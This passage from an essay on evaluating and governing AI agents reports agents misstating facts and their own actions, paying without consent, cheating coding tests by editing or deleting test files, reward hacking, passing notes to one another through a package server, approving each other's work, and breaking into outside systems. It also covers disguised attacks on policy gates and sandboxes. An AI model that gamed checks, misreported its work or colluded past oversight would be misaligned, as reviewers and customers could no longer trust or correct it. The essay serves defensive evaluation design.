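An evaluator can also use the rules to decide whether a success counts. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right end state through a breach of procedure. They ran three models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. A run passed their stricter test only if it also met six conditions:

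- the agent's actions followed the policy
- it described the policy accurately
- it did what it claimed to have done
- it reported data accurately
- it respected the customer's wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

| Domain | Model | Success rate | Success rate with procedure | Share of successes cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Shop | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
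| Shop | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

When Cao and colleagues counted breaches of procedure, the models' ranking changed as well as their scores. Mistral-Large-3 no longer beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks. GPT-5 remained the best, but it completed only 24% of the shop tasks properly in all four attempts.

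In one airline run, Kimi-K2-Thinking made exactly the changes to a customer's booking that the benchmark required. But it had told him that his connecting flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m. When the airline's system rejected the certificate he had chosen for payment, the agent switched to his gift card without asking. A gateway could have stopped the switch by requiring consent for each payment method. It would not have stopped the wrong departure time, because that appeared only in a message.

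Many of the breaches were of that second kind. Actions or decisions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's errors in the corrupt airline successes, 30% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 24% of Mistral-Large-3's. Most of the rest were false statements about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions, which a gateway that checks only tool calls would miss.

The stricter scores depend heavily on GPT-5, which judged every condition except task success. τ-bench's own rules determined that one, and GPT-5 judged the other six. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen errors that GPT-5 had reported. They also read all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 94–95% of them. If a tenth of the cancelled successes were sound, GPT-5's shop score would rise only from 0.58 to about 0.60. But the human checks covered only errors that GPT-5 had reported, so nobody knows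 how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so self-preference may account for some of its lead.

Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their test treats every breach alike, so an unanswered question cancels a pass just as an unauthorised payment does. The shop should decide before testing which breaches cancel a pass. Paying without an identity check should, but an unanswered question about delivery times could lower a separate service score instead.

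### What stricter control costs

Jing measured how much security a governed system gains and how much useful work it loses. The system separates four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor rechecks the approval before running it, and an auditor reviews the log. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks and 117 working, disguised attacks, such as a command that reaches a protected file by spelling its path differently.

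| Configuration | Disguised attacks that got through | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of the command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full policy system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full policy system with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files a program may change. It accounts for the last large fall in successful attacks and for all of the refused work. The policy gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked, so some legitimate tasks passed the gate and then failed. Making the gate and the sandbox allow the same folders might recover much of that work with little loss of security.

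In these figures, as in Jing's test of prompts, an action that should wait for a person counts as having gone ahead. The sandbox results come from a simulation of the sandbox, which originally refused 20.4% of the legitimate tasks. Jing corrected this to 11.1% after finding that the simulation had counted reading files as changing them. The corrected figure is based on six refusals among 54 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 22%.

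Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that tested it fairly, five (7.6%) had an effect. That is almost the simulated rate, but the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would work. One deleted a file on another drive, outside the area that the sandbox was supposed to protect. Switching the sandbox off gave firmer evidence of its value. Of 88 attacks that it had refused or could have refused, 45 went ahead only with the sandbox off, and none did so only with it on. All these results come from one researcher using one Windows computer.

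Palumbo and colleagues found a larger drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without FORGE, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. One set of rules, which checked whether the user had requested each action, cut successful attacks to 0.9% and completed tasks to 62.5%. A stricter set blocked any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted text. It cut successful attacks only slightly further, to 0.6%, but reduced completed tasks to 33.2%. If the shop treated customers' messages as untrusted text, the stricter rules would block every refund.

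The effect of policy controls on task success depends on the work as well as the rules. On τ²-Bench, which had no attacker and where the rules expressed the company's own policy, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. Not every model improved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

### Missing rules and mistaken ones

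FORGE's guarantee covers only the policy as written. Suppose the shop writes its identity rule for the refund tool and later gives the agent another tool that issues store credit. The agent can then give an impostor €80 of credit without breaking any rule. If the gateway blocks every action that no rule allows, the same oversight will block legitimate work instead, so staff will notice it and can correct it.

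A team may use a language model to turn a written policy into rules, but the model can drop a condition or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a source in the policy. These checks won't catch a mistake in the policy itself, which is one reason *PolicyGuide* (2026) calls for the policy's owners to review what a model generates.

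Different kinds of rules also catch different faults. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that plan machine maintenance, separates rules about a value's source from rules about whether the value is physically plausible. The refund shop could need both, because an amount of €8,000 for a kettle may satisfy a source rule by coming straight from the order record and still be a typing error.

Other conditions depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to take store credit instead of money. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second model read the whole dialogue before each change. This raised the share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points for the three models tested. The second model can misread the dialogue, so this kind of control is less certain than a rule that checks records.

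Rules that are too strict can be hard to spot, because refusing too much looks like caution. A programming error in Jing's gate made it refuse every request of two kinds, which made the system appear safer. Before relying on a rule, the shop can replay runs that people have already approved and see which calls the rule would refuse. It also has to decide whether calls should go through when the gateway breaks down. Reddy and colleagues' gates let them through to avoid blocking legitimate work, but a shop would probably want payments to stop.

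An agent can also use a permitted service for a purpose that no rule describes, as OpenAI's agents did when they left each other messages on a server meant for installing software. The support agent could do the same with the staff notes on each order. A rule can limit who writes a note and how long it is, but "customer called twice, see order 5170" could be an ordinary remark or a message to another copy of the agent. If the shop anticipates this, it can stop agents from reading each other's notes. Otherwise, the gateway will record every note as an allowed action, and only someone who reads the notes is likely to find the misuse.

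## Semantic judgment and how the checks combine

Semantic judgment is an assessment of meaning by a person or a judge model. The shop needs it to interpret the refund agent's staff notes and to answer questions about honesty, relevance and purpose.

- Is the explanation honest? The customer is entitled to her €80, but the agent pays it and calls it a one-off favour.
- Does the answer address the request? The customer asked to exchange a kettle for a larger one, and the agent refunded it.
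- Does a correct-looking result defeat the purpose? The customer wrote that she could no longer use her old bank account, and the agent sent the money there.

In all these cases the ledger shows a single refund of the right amount after an identity check. The shop can turn some of these faults into rules once it knows about them, for example by making the agent confirm the account. But it can't write a rule in advance for everything a customer might say.

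### What to show a judge model

A judge model works from a rubric, which is a list of questions with a description of what earns each answer. Anthropic's example for a refund agent asks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension, and an "Unknown" option so that a judge without enough information doesn't have to guess. One entry in the shop's rubric could read:

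- Question: does the agent describe the refund truthfully?
- Evidence: the conversation, the refund policy, and the payment service's record of the amount, date and destination.
- Pass: every statement about the refund matches the record and the policy.
- Fail: at least one statement does not. Quote it.
- Unknown: the evidence does not settle a statement.

A question like "Was the agent helpful?" would leave the judge to decide what helpful means.

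Some evidence, such as an earlier verdict, can mislead a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could inspect the agent's working environment. When the researchers stated an earlier verdict in the prompt, the judges abandoned many correct verdicts on all five datasets. The commercial models did so more often when they investigated more, apparently because they looked for support for the earlier verdict. The paper argues that judges should be trained to test an earlier verdict against the evidence, rather than having it hidden from them. Until judges can do that reliably, the shop loses little by leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

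It is less clear whether to hide the agent's closing message from the judge. Advani's judges took confident closing language as a sign that the task was complete. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a randomised test in which three judges assessed code with and without the agent's message. On code that had failed its tests, adding the message changed the acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Li's judges could read the code, whereas Advani's had to infer from a conversation whether a database had changed. A confident message may influence a judge more when the judge has less other evidence. In any case, a judge that checks how the agent described a refund has to read the description.

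### Comparing the judge with people

The shop needs to know how often the judge is wrong before relying on its verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a team runs the judge on items that experts have labelled, measures the agreement, studies the mismatches, revises the judge's prompt and repeats. The shop could do this for the refund agent in five steps.

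1. Draw runs at random and have staff label each one good or bad without seeing the judge's verdict.
2. Give the judge the same runs, with the evidence it will have in normal use.
3. Count separately the share of good runs it accepts and the share of bad runs it rejects.
4. Read the disagreements and improve the rubric.
5. Repeat the count on labelled runs that nobody used to improve the rubric.

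A judge can have high overall agreement with the staff and still be useless. If 90% of the runs are good, a judge that accepts every run agrees with the staff 90% of the time but rejects no bad runs. A rubric that the shop has adjusted to fit certain runs will also look more accurate on those runs than on new ones.

Human experts also disagree with each other. In a set of web-agent runs that Li reanalysed, two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of the 84 runs they had both labelled. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore come from an unclear rubric or a mistaken label.

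### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the agent's runs. In the comparison with staff, it accepted 95% of good runs and rejected 70% of bad ones, so it wrongly accepted the other 30%. The passes are a mixture of good runs and bad runs:

observed pass rate = true rate × good runs accepted + (1 − true rate) × bad runs accepted.

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

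true rate = (observed pass rate − bad runs accepted) / (good runs accepted − bad runs accepted)

= (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 77%.

Now suppose the shop releases a new version of the agent that writes more persuasively. The judge still accepts 95% of good runs, but rejects only 50% of bad ones. If it again passes 80% of the runs, the true rate is

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 67%.

A shop that kept using the old error rates would report 77% for both versions and miss a fall of ten points.

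Uncertainty in the error rates also makes the corrected rate uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that evaluations with judge models typically report a figure without a confidence interval. If the 70% came from 100 bad runs, the judge's real rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Because of that alone, the agent's true rate could be anywhere from 73% to 80%. If the judge accepted good and bad runs equally often, the denominator would be zero and no correction would be possible.

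### When the judge's errors change with the agent

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine what happens when a team measures a judge's errors on one agent and applies those measurements to another. One uses proofs and simulations, and the other tests live judges.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove how large the error becomes. They assume that the judge's mistakes depend on what is in a run and whether it succeeded, and not on which agent produced it. Agents still differ in the runs they produce, for example in length, so the judge can have different average error rates for each. With enough data, the corrected rate is then wrong by

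[true rate × rise in good runs accepted + (1 − true rate) × fall in bad runs rejected] / (good runs accepted − bad runs accepted),

where the denominator uses the old error rates. In the refund example this is (0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 0.20) / 0.65 ≈ 0.10, the ten points that the shop missed.

Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents. Even when they gave the correction exact average error rates, its estimates were wrong by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Estimates that used a random sample of human labels had an average error below 0.3 points for every agent. The researchers chose how the simulated judge's accuracy varied, so these figures show how badly the correction can fail, but not how often it does with real judges.

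In Li's main experiment, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash assessed repairs by 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each model received the fault description and the proposed repair, but not the test results, which served as the reference. The coding agents all used the same simple harness with different models or settings.

The judges often accepted repairs that had failed the tests. GPT-5 mini and Gemini typically accepted about 66% of an agent's failed repairs, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%, but the rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed repairs and 69% of another's. On the same tasks, the acceptance rate for failed repairs was 21–26 percentage points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the other half. A follow-up with eight configurations of another harness found the same pattern, although it reused these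 tasks.

Li also compared 20 pairs of successive versions. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between versions were wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons.

The correction did harm because the raw scores contained two errors that partly cancelled. A weak judge understates real differences between agents, and these judges also tended to favour the newer version. The correction removed the understatement but magnified the bias. Suppose two versions both succeed 70% of the time, and the judge rejects 70% of the old version's bad runs but only 60% of the new version's. The new version's judged score is then 3 points higher. Correcting both scores with the error rates from the old version increases this false gain to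 3 / 0.65 ≈ 4.6 points. Li's judges were much worse at telling good runs from bad, so the correction multiplied their errors by far more.

The correction also magnifies random noise, so it would have done some damage even if the judges' errors had not varied with the agent. In Li's simulations of that case, it multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The correction may also do less damage with a better judge. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped responding partway through the experiment, but on the tasks it completed, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

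The tests are an imperfect reference. In a sample of repairs that failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, another model, which could see the official repairs, disputed the test result for 23%. Nobody has yet completed the human review that would settle how many of these the judges got right. But the disputes were no more common for successful agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern.

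By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a stable ratio between human and judge scores on most of its measures across the modes it tested, and recommended a simple correction factor for each measure. Both findings may be right, since the studies used different tasks and measures. But the shop can't know which finding applies to its new agent without labelling some of that agent's runs, and it could use those labels to measure the new error rates directly.

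### Four refund runs

The shop can use the check best suited to each question. In the table, the payment check requires one €80 refund on the order. The identity rule requires a successful identity check before the refund, and the gateway records its decisions without enforcing them. The judge applies the rubric entry on truthfulness. In the last run, the agent refunds the customer's card but tells her she has received store credit.

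| Run | Payment check | Identity rule | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Claimed but not done | **Fail** | No refund to assess | Fail, if it uses the payment record |
| Done without the identity check | Pass | **Fail** | Pass, because the message is truthful |
| Done but misdescribed to the customer | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

The bold entries mark the checks the shop should rely on for each fault. The judge may also notice the missing payment, but the payment check costs less and doesn't depend on how the agent writes. *GAUGE* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated customer conversations. A free check of whether the conversation had finished tracked the real results of badly broken agents better than the full set of judge-based checks did, but the judge was still needed to detect faults of meaning.

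### Three ways to catch a cheating agent

*EvilGenie* directly compares deterministic and semantic checks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back up to 30% of each problem's tests, watched for changes to the test files and had judge models read the finished code. People then reviewed the flagged cases. For nine problems, the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers.

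| Method | What it found | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven had cheated and three used a shortcut that works only for some inputs | The other four were honest but slow or incomplete. Three further shortcuts passed every test |
| Detection of edited test files | One agent changed the test script once and deleted test files five times | The deletions came after the agent had passed, and the program submitted after the change was correct. It could not detect answers written into the code |
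| GPT-5 as judge | Every known cheat on the 145 sound problems | One false alarm on the sound problems, and two false alarms and two misses on the other nine |

The judge did best, but the comparison is based on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating in the 308 programs used to test the judges. People reviewed only a few of the programs that no method had flagged, so cheating that every method missed would probably have been counted as honest work. The programs were also short, and Zhong and colleagues found that judge models were much worse at detecting cheating in larger software projects than in short problems like these.

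The other methods are still worth using. Hidden tests cost less than a judge model, and an agent can't change their results by arguing. An edited test file shows that the agent changed something it should have left alone, even if its program is correct. In both cases that the judge missed, the agents had made adjustments to fit faulty test cases. The judge had not seen those test cases, so the adjustments may have looked like honest mistakes.

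### Requiring every check or averaging them

The shop then needs a rule for combining the separate verdicts. Anthropic describes three options: weighted scoring, where the combined score must reach a threshold; binary scoring, where every grader must pass the run; and hybrids of the two.

Averaging lets a good result on one check make up for a failure on another. The run without an identity check passes two of the three checks, so it scores 67% and would clear a 60% threshold. An agent that skips the identity check in 10 of 100 runs and does everything else correctly averages 97%. If each run must pass every check, the same agent scores 90%, and the shop can see that one run in ten was unacceptable.

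The cost of requiring every check is more false alarms. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of sound runs, and do so independently, they together reject

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of sound runs. Ten such checks would reject 40%. The shop has to allow for this when it sets a threshold, because even a perfect agent would score only about 86% with three checks. Rerunning a rejected case until it passes would not be a fair remedy, since it would also give faulty agents more chances.

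A majority vote would wrongly reject fewer than 1% of sound runs, but it suits checks that all test for the same fault. Here each of the three checks covers a different fault, so the other two would usually outvote the one that found it. A majority vote would pass a run without an identity check about 90% of the time.

A hybrid suits the refund agent best. Every run must pay the refund, check identity and send a truthful message. Tone and brevity can go into an average that helps the shop compare acceptable agents. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because an agent that checks identity but fails to pay is closer to working than one that fails at once. Partial credit helps developers improve the agent, even though the customer in such a run gets no refund.

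A strict rule for combining checks can't make up for a weak check. If the judge misses 30% of untruthful messages and no other check covers them, that 30% will get through under any combining rule.

### Models propose checks and a program computes the verdict

The refund shop knows its checks in advance, but an evaluator with many unfamiliar tasks may want models to devise them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models devise the checks but no model can award a pass.

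1. One model lists the claims in the agent's work.
2. Another turns the task into a list of required checks. It doesn't see the agent's account or its results, so the agent can't narrow the goal.
3. A critic looks for cases where faulty work would pass the checks or correct work would fail.
4. Other models choose a way to carry out each check, run it and review the evidence.
5. An ordinary program combines the results by fixed rules.

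The program marks the work as refuted if sound evidence shows that the work breaks an essential requirement. If a check crashes or its review fails, and nothing refutes the work, the verdict is "unverified". The agent's own record is never enough to verify the final result, so at least one check has to examine the files or system the agent left behind.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using five recorded runs of each task. For 36 tasks, some runs had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The system ranked a passing run first for 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored the transcripts. A tie for first counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed. This rule may have helped the system, which is more likely to produce ties because it sorts runs into a few broad verdicts.

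The verifier also refuted a solution that had passed the benchmark. The task was to compute a particular property of small matrices faster than a standard library. The agent used a shortcut formula for the smallest matrices, and the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the answer broke the task's stated requirement. The benchmark had tested only one matrix of each size for correctness. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it could also be a careless numerical error. Anyone can rerun the saved input to confirm the failure, but they could not check a judge's score of 0.5 that way.

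The six unsuccessful cases show how much still depends on the models. In two, the system accepted faulty work after checking it against something the agent had produced, such as a database the agent had repaired. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it took the expected amount from the agent's notes. In two others, the system read an instruction too literally and rejected the only passing run. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

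The roles were also less separate than the design suggests, because they all used the same model and, in these experiments, only their instructions limited which tools each could use. Verification took tens of minutes per run, so it makes more sense for a few important decisions than for every €80 refund.

### When to ask a person

A person should review a run when a judge returns "Unknown", a verifier returns "unverified", or two checks contradict each other. For example, the judge might accept a message about a refund that the ledger doesn't show. That run has already failed the payment check, but a person can find out whether the judge misread the record or never received it.

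Close comparisons also need a person. When *GAUGE* used judges to choose between agents of nearly equal quality, the best judge chose wrongly in 27 of 87 pairs. Averaging four judges gave the same error rate, because they tended to fail on the same pairs. When the judges declined to choose if the gap was within the range of chance, the error rate on the remaining pairs fell from 31% to 15%, but a person still has to decide the pairs they decline.

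The shop can't assume that a judge it trusts with one kind of work will be reliable on another. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to certify which of a judge's verdicts are reliable enough to use without human review. One strong model qualified for about 70% of verdicts on a set of web tasks and for none on a set of tool-use tasks. Four of the six configurations of leading models didn't qualify for any verdicts. Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't help, because it leaves the runs in the same order. If the judge ranks bad runs above good ones, the shop needs a different judge.

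People should also review cases where a mistake would do serious harm. The voice-agent study found that judges differed most from people on its safety measures, and it recommends human validation for those. The shop might rely on the checks alone for an €80 refund but have staff read every test run in which the agent discusses a dangerous product.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Random human audits let the shop measure the judge's mistakes without relying on the judge. The people doing the audits can be wrong too, but the shop doesn't need an endless chain of checkers because it doesn't need a perfect evaluator at the top.

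Suppose the judge passes 80% of the new agent's 1,000 test runs. After the runs finish, the shop draws 100 at random and has staff label them. The judge wrongly passed 16 of these and wrongly failed 3, so it overstated the success rate by 13 points. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 runs is 80 − 13 = 67%, give or take about 8 points. This method works no matter how the judge's errors vary from agent to agent, because the sample comes from the current agent's runs and neither the agent nor the judge chose it.

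The staff's labels alone would have given the same 67%, give or take about 9 points, so the judge added little precision. Li also found only a small gain with real judges. In audits of 80 tasks, using the judge narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only about 5%. In Li's example, the true difference is 5 points and the versions have different outcomes on a quarter of 300 tasks. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 217 labelled tasks without a judge and 202 with a fairly good one. A judge is more useful for finding suspicious runs and deciding which comparisons to audit.

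The shop should set the size of the audit beforehand. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluator who recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations, so an evaluator who stops when the result looks good can easily be wrong. Ameur and colleagues also describe a wider interval that remains valid under repeated checking.

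Random audits can miss rare faults. If 2% of the passes are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong pass, but it would probably miss a fault that occurs in one run out of 1,000. The shop can test whether the judge catches rare faults by planting them. It takes sound runs, changes one thing in each, such as the amount in the agent's message, and counts how many the judge rejects. No other evaluator has to confirm that these runs are faulty, because the shop introduced the faults itself.

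To check the staff, the shop can plant faults among the runs they audit as well. If it plants 30 and the staff catch them all without knowing which runs contain them, they probably miss fewer than 10% of faults of that kind.

The shop should make new planted faults from each new agent's runs. Li points out that a fixed set of labelled examples can reveal a change in the judge, but not a new agent whose mistakes are more convincing. Planted faults cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, and they may be easier to spot than real ones. The shop therefore also needs random audits, which can turn up faults that nobody expected.

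Neither method can determine what the shop should count as a good run. In another of Li's experiments, judges compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on τ-bench's shop tasks. The benchmark put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put it almost 18 points ahead. Much of the disagreement seems to come from a policy rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the benchmark's database check did not count the violations. The judge had instructions to consider whether the agent followed the policy, so its verdict was defensible. The shop should decide whether the rule matters before anyone labels a run, because more labels would not resolve the disagreement without that decision.

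## Who may authorize release

Whoever authorizes an agent's release decides to accept the risk that remains. A verdict on what the evidence shows about the agent is not enough to make that decision, even when the evidence is very good, because no test can determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it.

If the refund agent passes all 300 of its final test runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At 10,000 refunds a month, that could mean 100 wrong ones, or €8,000 at €80 each. Whether the shop should accept this depends on how much the agent saves, and on whether the losses fall on the shop or on customers whose accounts an impostor has used. The same 300 passes might justify releasing the agent for refunds of up to €100 but not for refunds of €8,000.

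A failed test doesn't settle whether to release an agent. As El Filali and Bedar point out, a failure can come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, so the person who decides needs to know how the grader reached the verdict. But someone keen to release the agent will readily find such an explanation. The shop should therefore keep the grader's verdict unchanged and separately record the release decision, with the name of the person who made it, the exact version, the permitted uses and any known faults that person accepted. If the agent later pays an impostor, the shop can tell whether the evidence was wrong or somebody took a known risk.

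### Keeping the author from approving

Companies face this decision most often over an agent's work, such as a coding agent's change to the refund procedure. The author of a change should not be able to approve it. Jing's tests showed that writing this rule into a prompt gives little protection, so the software that installs changes should enforce it, for example in five steps.

1. The coding agent submits its change from an account that can propose changes but can't install them.
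2. A release service that the agent can't edit gathers everything that will run and calculates a hash of it.
3. The graders test that copy, and the service attaches their verdicts to the hash.
4. A reviewer reads the change and approves the hash from a separate account.
5. The service confirms that the reviewer wrote no part of the change, then installs exactly the copy with that hash.

The agent and the person who approves its changes have to have separate accounts in practice. If the agent runs on an engineer's laptop with her password, it can approve its own change in her name, and the log will show her approval even though only the agent acted.

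Approval has to specify an exact version because a small edit can undo what the reviewer agreed to. Suppose a reviewer approves "version 2" of a shop's refund agent, which passes refund requests above €500 to a member of staff. The coding agent then fixes a spelling mistake and also raises the limit to €5,000. If the approval applies to anything called "version 2", it covers the new limit too. A hash of the code would catch this edit, but the agent's behaviour also depends on things the shop may store outside the code.

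| Change after approval | Approval of "version 2" | Approval of the code's hash | Approval of a hash of the code, prompt, policy and model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent raises the limit in the code | Still counts | Lapses | Lapses |
| Someone edits the prompt | Still counts | Still counts | Lapses |
| Someone replaces the refund policy | Still counts | Still counts | Lapses |
| The model's developer updates the model | Still counts | Still counts | Lapses only if the developer gives the update a new version name |

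### Approval by hash in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that applies these rules to agents. An agent may edit a Makefile, which is a file of commands for building software, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the bytes the person read, so any later edit invalidates it. Writing a program and running it require separate permissions. The researchers compare this separation to a rule for computer memory, under which a program may write to a region or run code from it, but never both, so an attacker who writes code there can't run it. A model without tools also reviews risky calls that another model proposes.

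L3M is also designed to save people's attention. Reading 200 changes a day at three minutes each takes ten hours, so a reviewer will soon approve them unread. Agents in L3M may therefore act without review when the system can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance. For anything else, the agent and the reviewing model first look for a safer way to do the same work. If they find none, a person decides, and she sees the action's effect instead of a command she would have to decode.

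The main evidence for L3M is a set of mathematical proofs about its code. Eisenach and colleagues proved that no agent can grant itself permissions, that an agent can't create a helper with more permissions than it has, and that under the default settings no agent can skip the review of an action that the system can neither undo nor confine. They acknowledge gaps in the proofs, including that they haven't proved that the software's build process stops anyone forging a permission, as it is meant to. Their initial trial on Terminal-Bench looked at how much agents can do without review, how useful their self-written tools are and what review costs. Proving that a review takes place doesn't show that the reviewer would notice a limit of €5,000.

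### Approved documents in ContextNest

An agent can also go wrong by following an outdated document, even if its code hasn't changed. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company had already revised, because its search tool returned an archived copy. ContextNest assigns each person the role of viewer, editor or reviewer for particular documents and applies a separation-of-duties rule to approval. Agents read only published versions, and a log records which version each agent used. The refund shop could use such a log to check which refund policy its agent had read before a disputed payment.

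In one of two experiments, Sulpovar and colleagues asked 30 questions of a collection that contained outdated versions. With ContextNest, 97% of the answers passed, compared with 90–93% with an ordinary keyword search. That is a difference of only one or two answers, but ContextNest needed only about a third as much input text. In the other experiment, they repeated 50 searches over 1,060 documents. ContextNest always returned the same documents for the same search, as did the keyword search. A common method that searches by similarity of meaning gave varying results for 80% of the searches.

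Neither experiment tested whether the approval rule works, for instance by having an editor try to publish her own document. ContextNest controls only what an agent reads, and Sulpovar and colleagues leave the authorization of the agent's actions to future work.

### Agents that approve one another

Two agents can follow the rule against self-approval and still defeat its purpose by approving each other's work. Suppose agent A writes the refund code and agent B approves it, then B writes the tests and A approves those. If both misread "within 14 days of delivery" in the same way, they will approve both the wrong code and the wrong tests. A longer ring, in which A approves B, B approves C and C approves A, has the same weakness.

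An agent can also effectively approve its own work without a ring of approvers. Agent A might start a helper, tell it what to look for and have it approve A's work. L3M's limit on helpers prevents this if A has no right to approve changes, because A can't pass on a right it lacks. But a person could still give two agents the right to approve each other's work.

If the release service records who started and instructed each agent, it can look for groups of agents that start, instruct or approve one another. It should treat each group as a single author and require an approval from outside the group. Using copies of one model as author and approver is a weaker form of the same problem, since the copies are likely to share mistakes. They may also cooperate without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. The shop might accept another agent's approval for small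 changes that it can easily reverse, and have staff audit a random sample of them. A person should always approve changes to the graders or the release service, because an agent that can alter either one could get any change approved.

### When the product is the model

A company that develops an AI model usually chooses the tests, runs them, publishes the results and decides whether to release the model. It can still assign some of these jobs to different employees. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, recommends in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that an audit check whether the company has an internal reviewer with enough authority and no direct part in developing or running the system.

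Internal tests can lead a company to stop a release. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This was a later version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in September. A company has little reason to invent a failure that delays its own product, so the result is credible even though OpenAI controlled the test. It is less informative about the models that OpenAI did release, because outsiders can't tell how many of those releases the company should have stopped.

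Developers also use their own models as evaluators. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models made the ratings. The figure measures the pace of Anthropic's work, not the safety of a product. But if Claude overrates work by Claude, the same bias could raise a safety score, and readers couldn't tell by how much. Having people rate a random sample of the same work would give an estimate of the bias.

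Outsiders can rarely check such figures. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. He adds that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

### What insiders and outsiders do better

The case for in-house evaluation is that a company's staff know how they trained the model, have full access to it and can test it quickly at every stage. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were also more mature than independent ones. Two trade associations told the agency that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their self-assessments.

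Testing at every stage matters because a model can do harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument. But the timing of the incident supports it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own testing.

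Insiders may judge their own work too kindly, and NTIA adds that their findings matter only if managers care about them. Outsiders can also bring skills that a company lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when they are needed.

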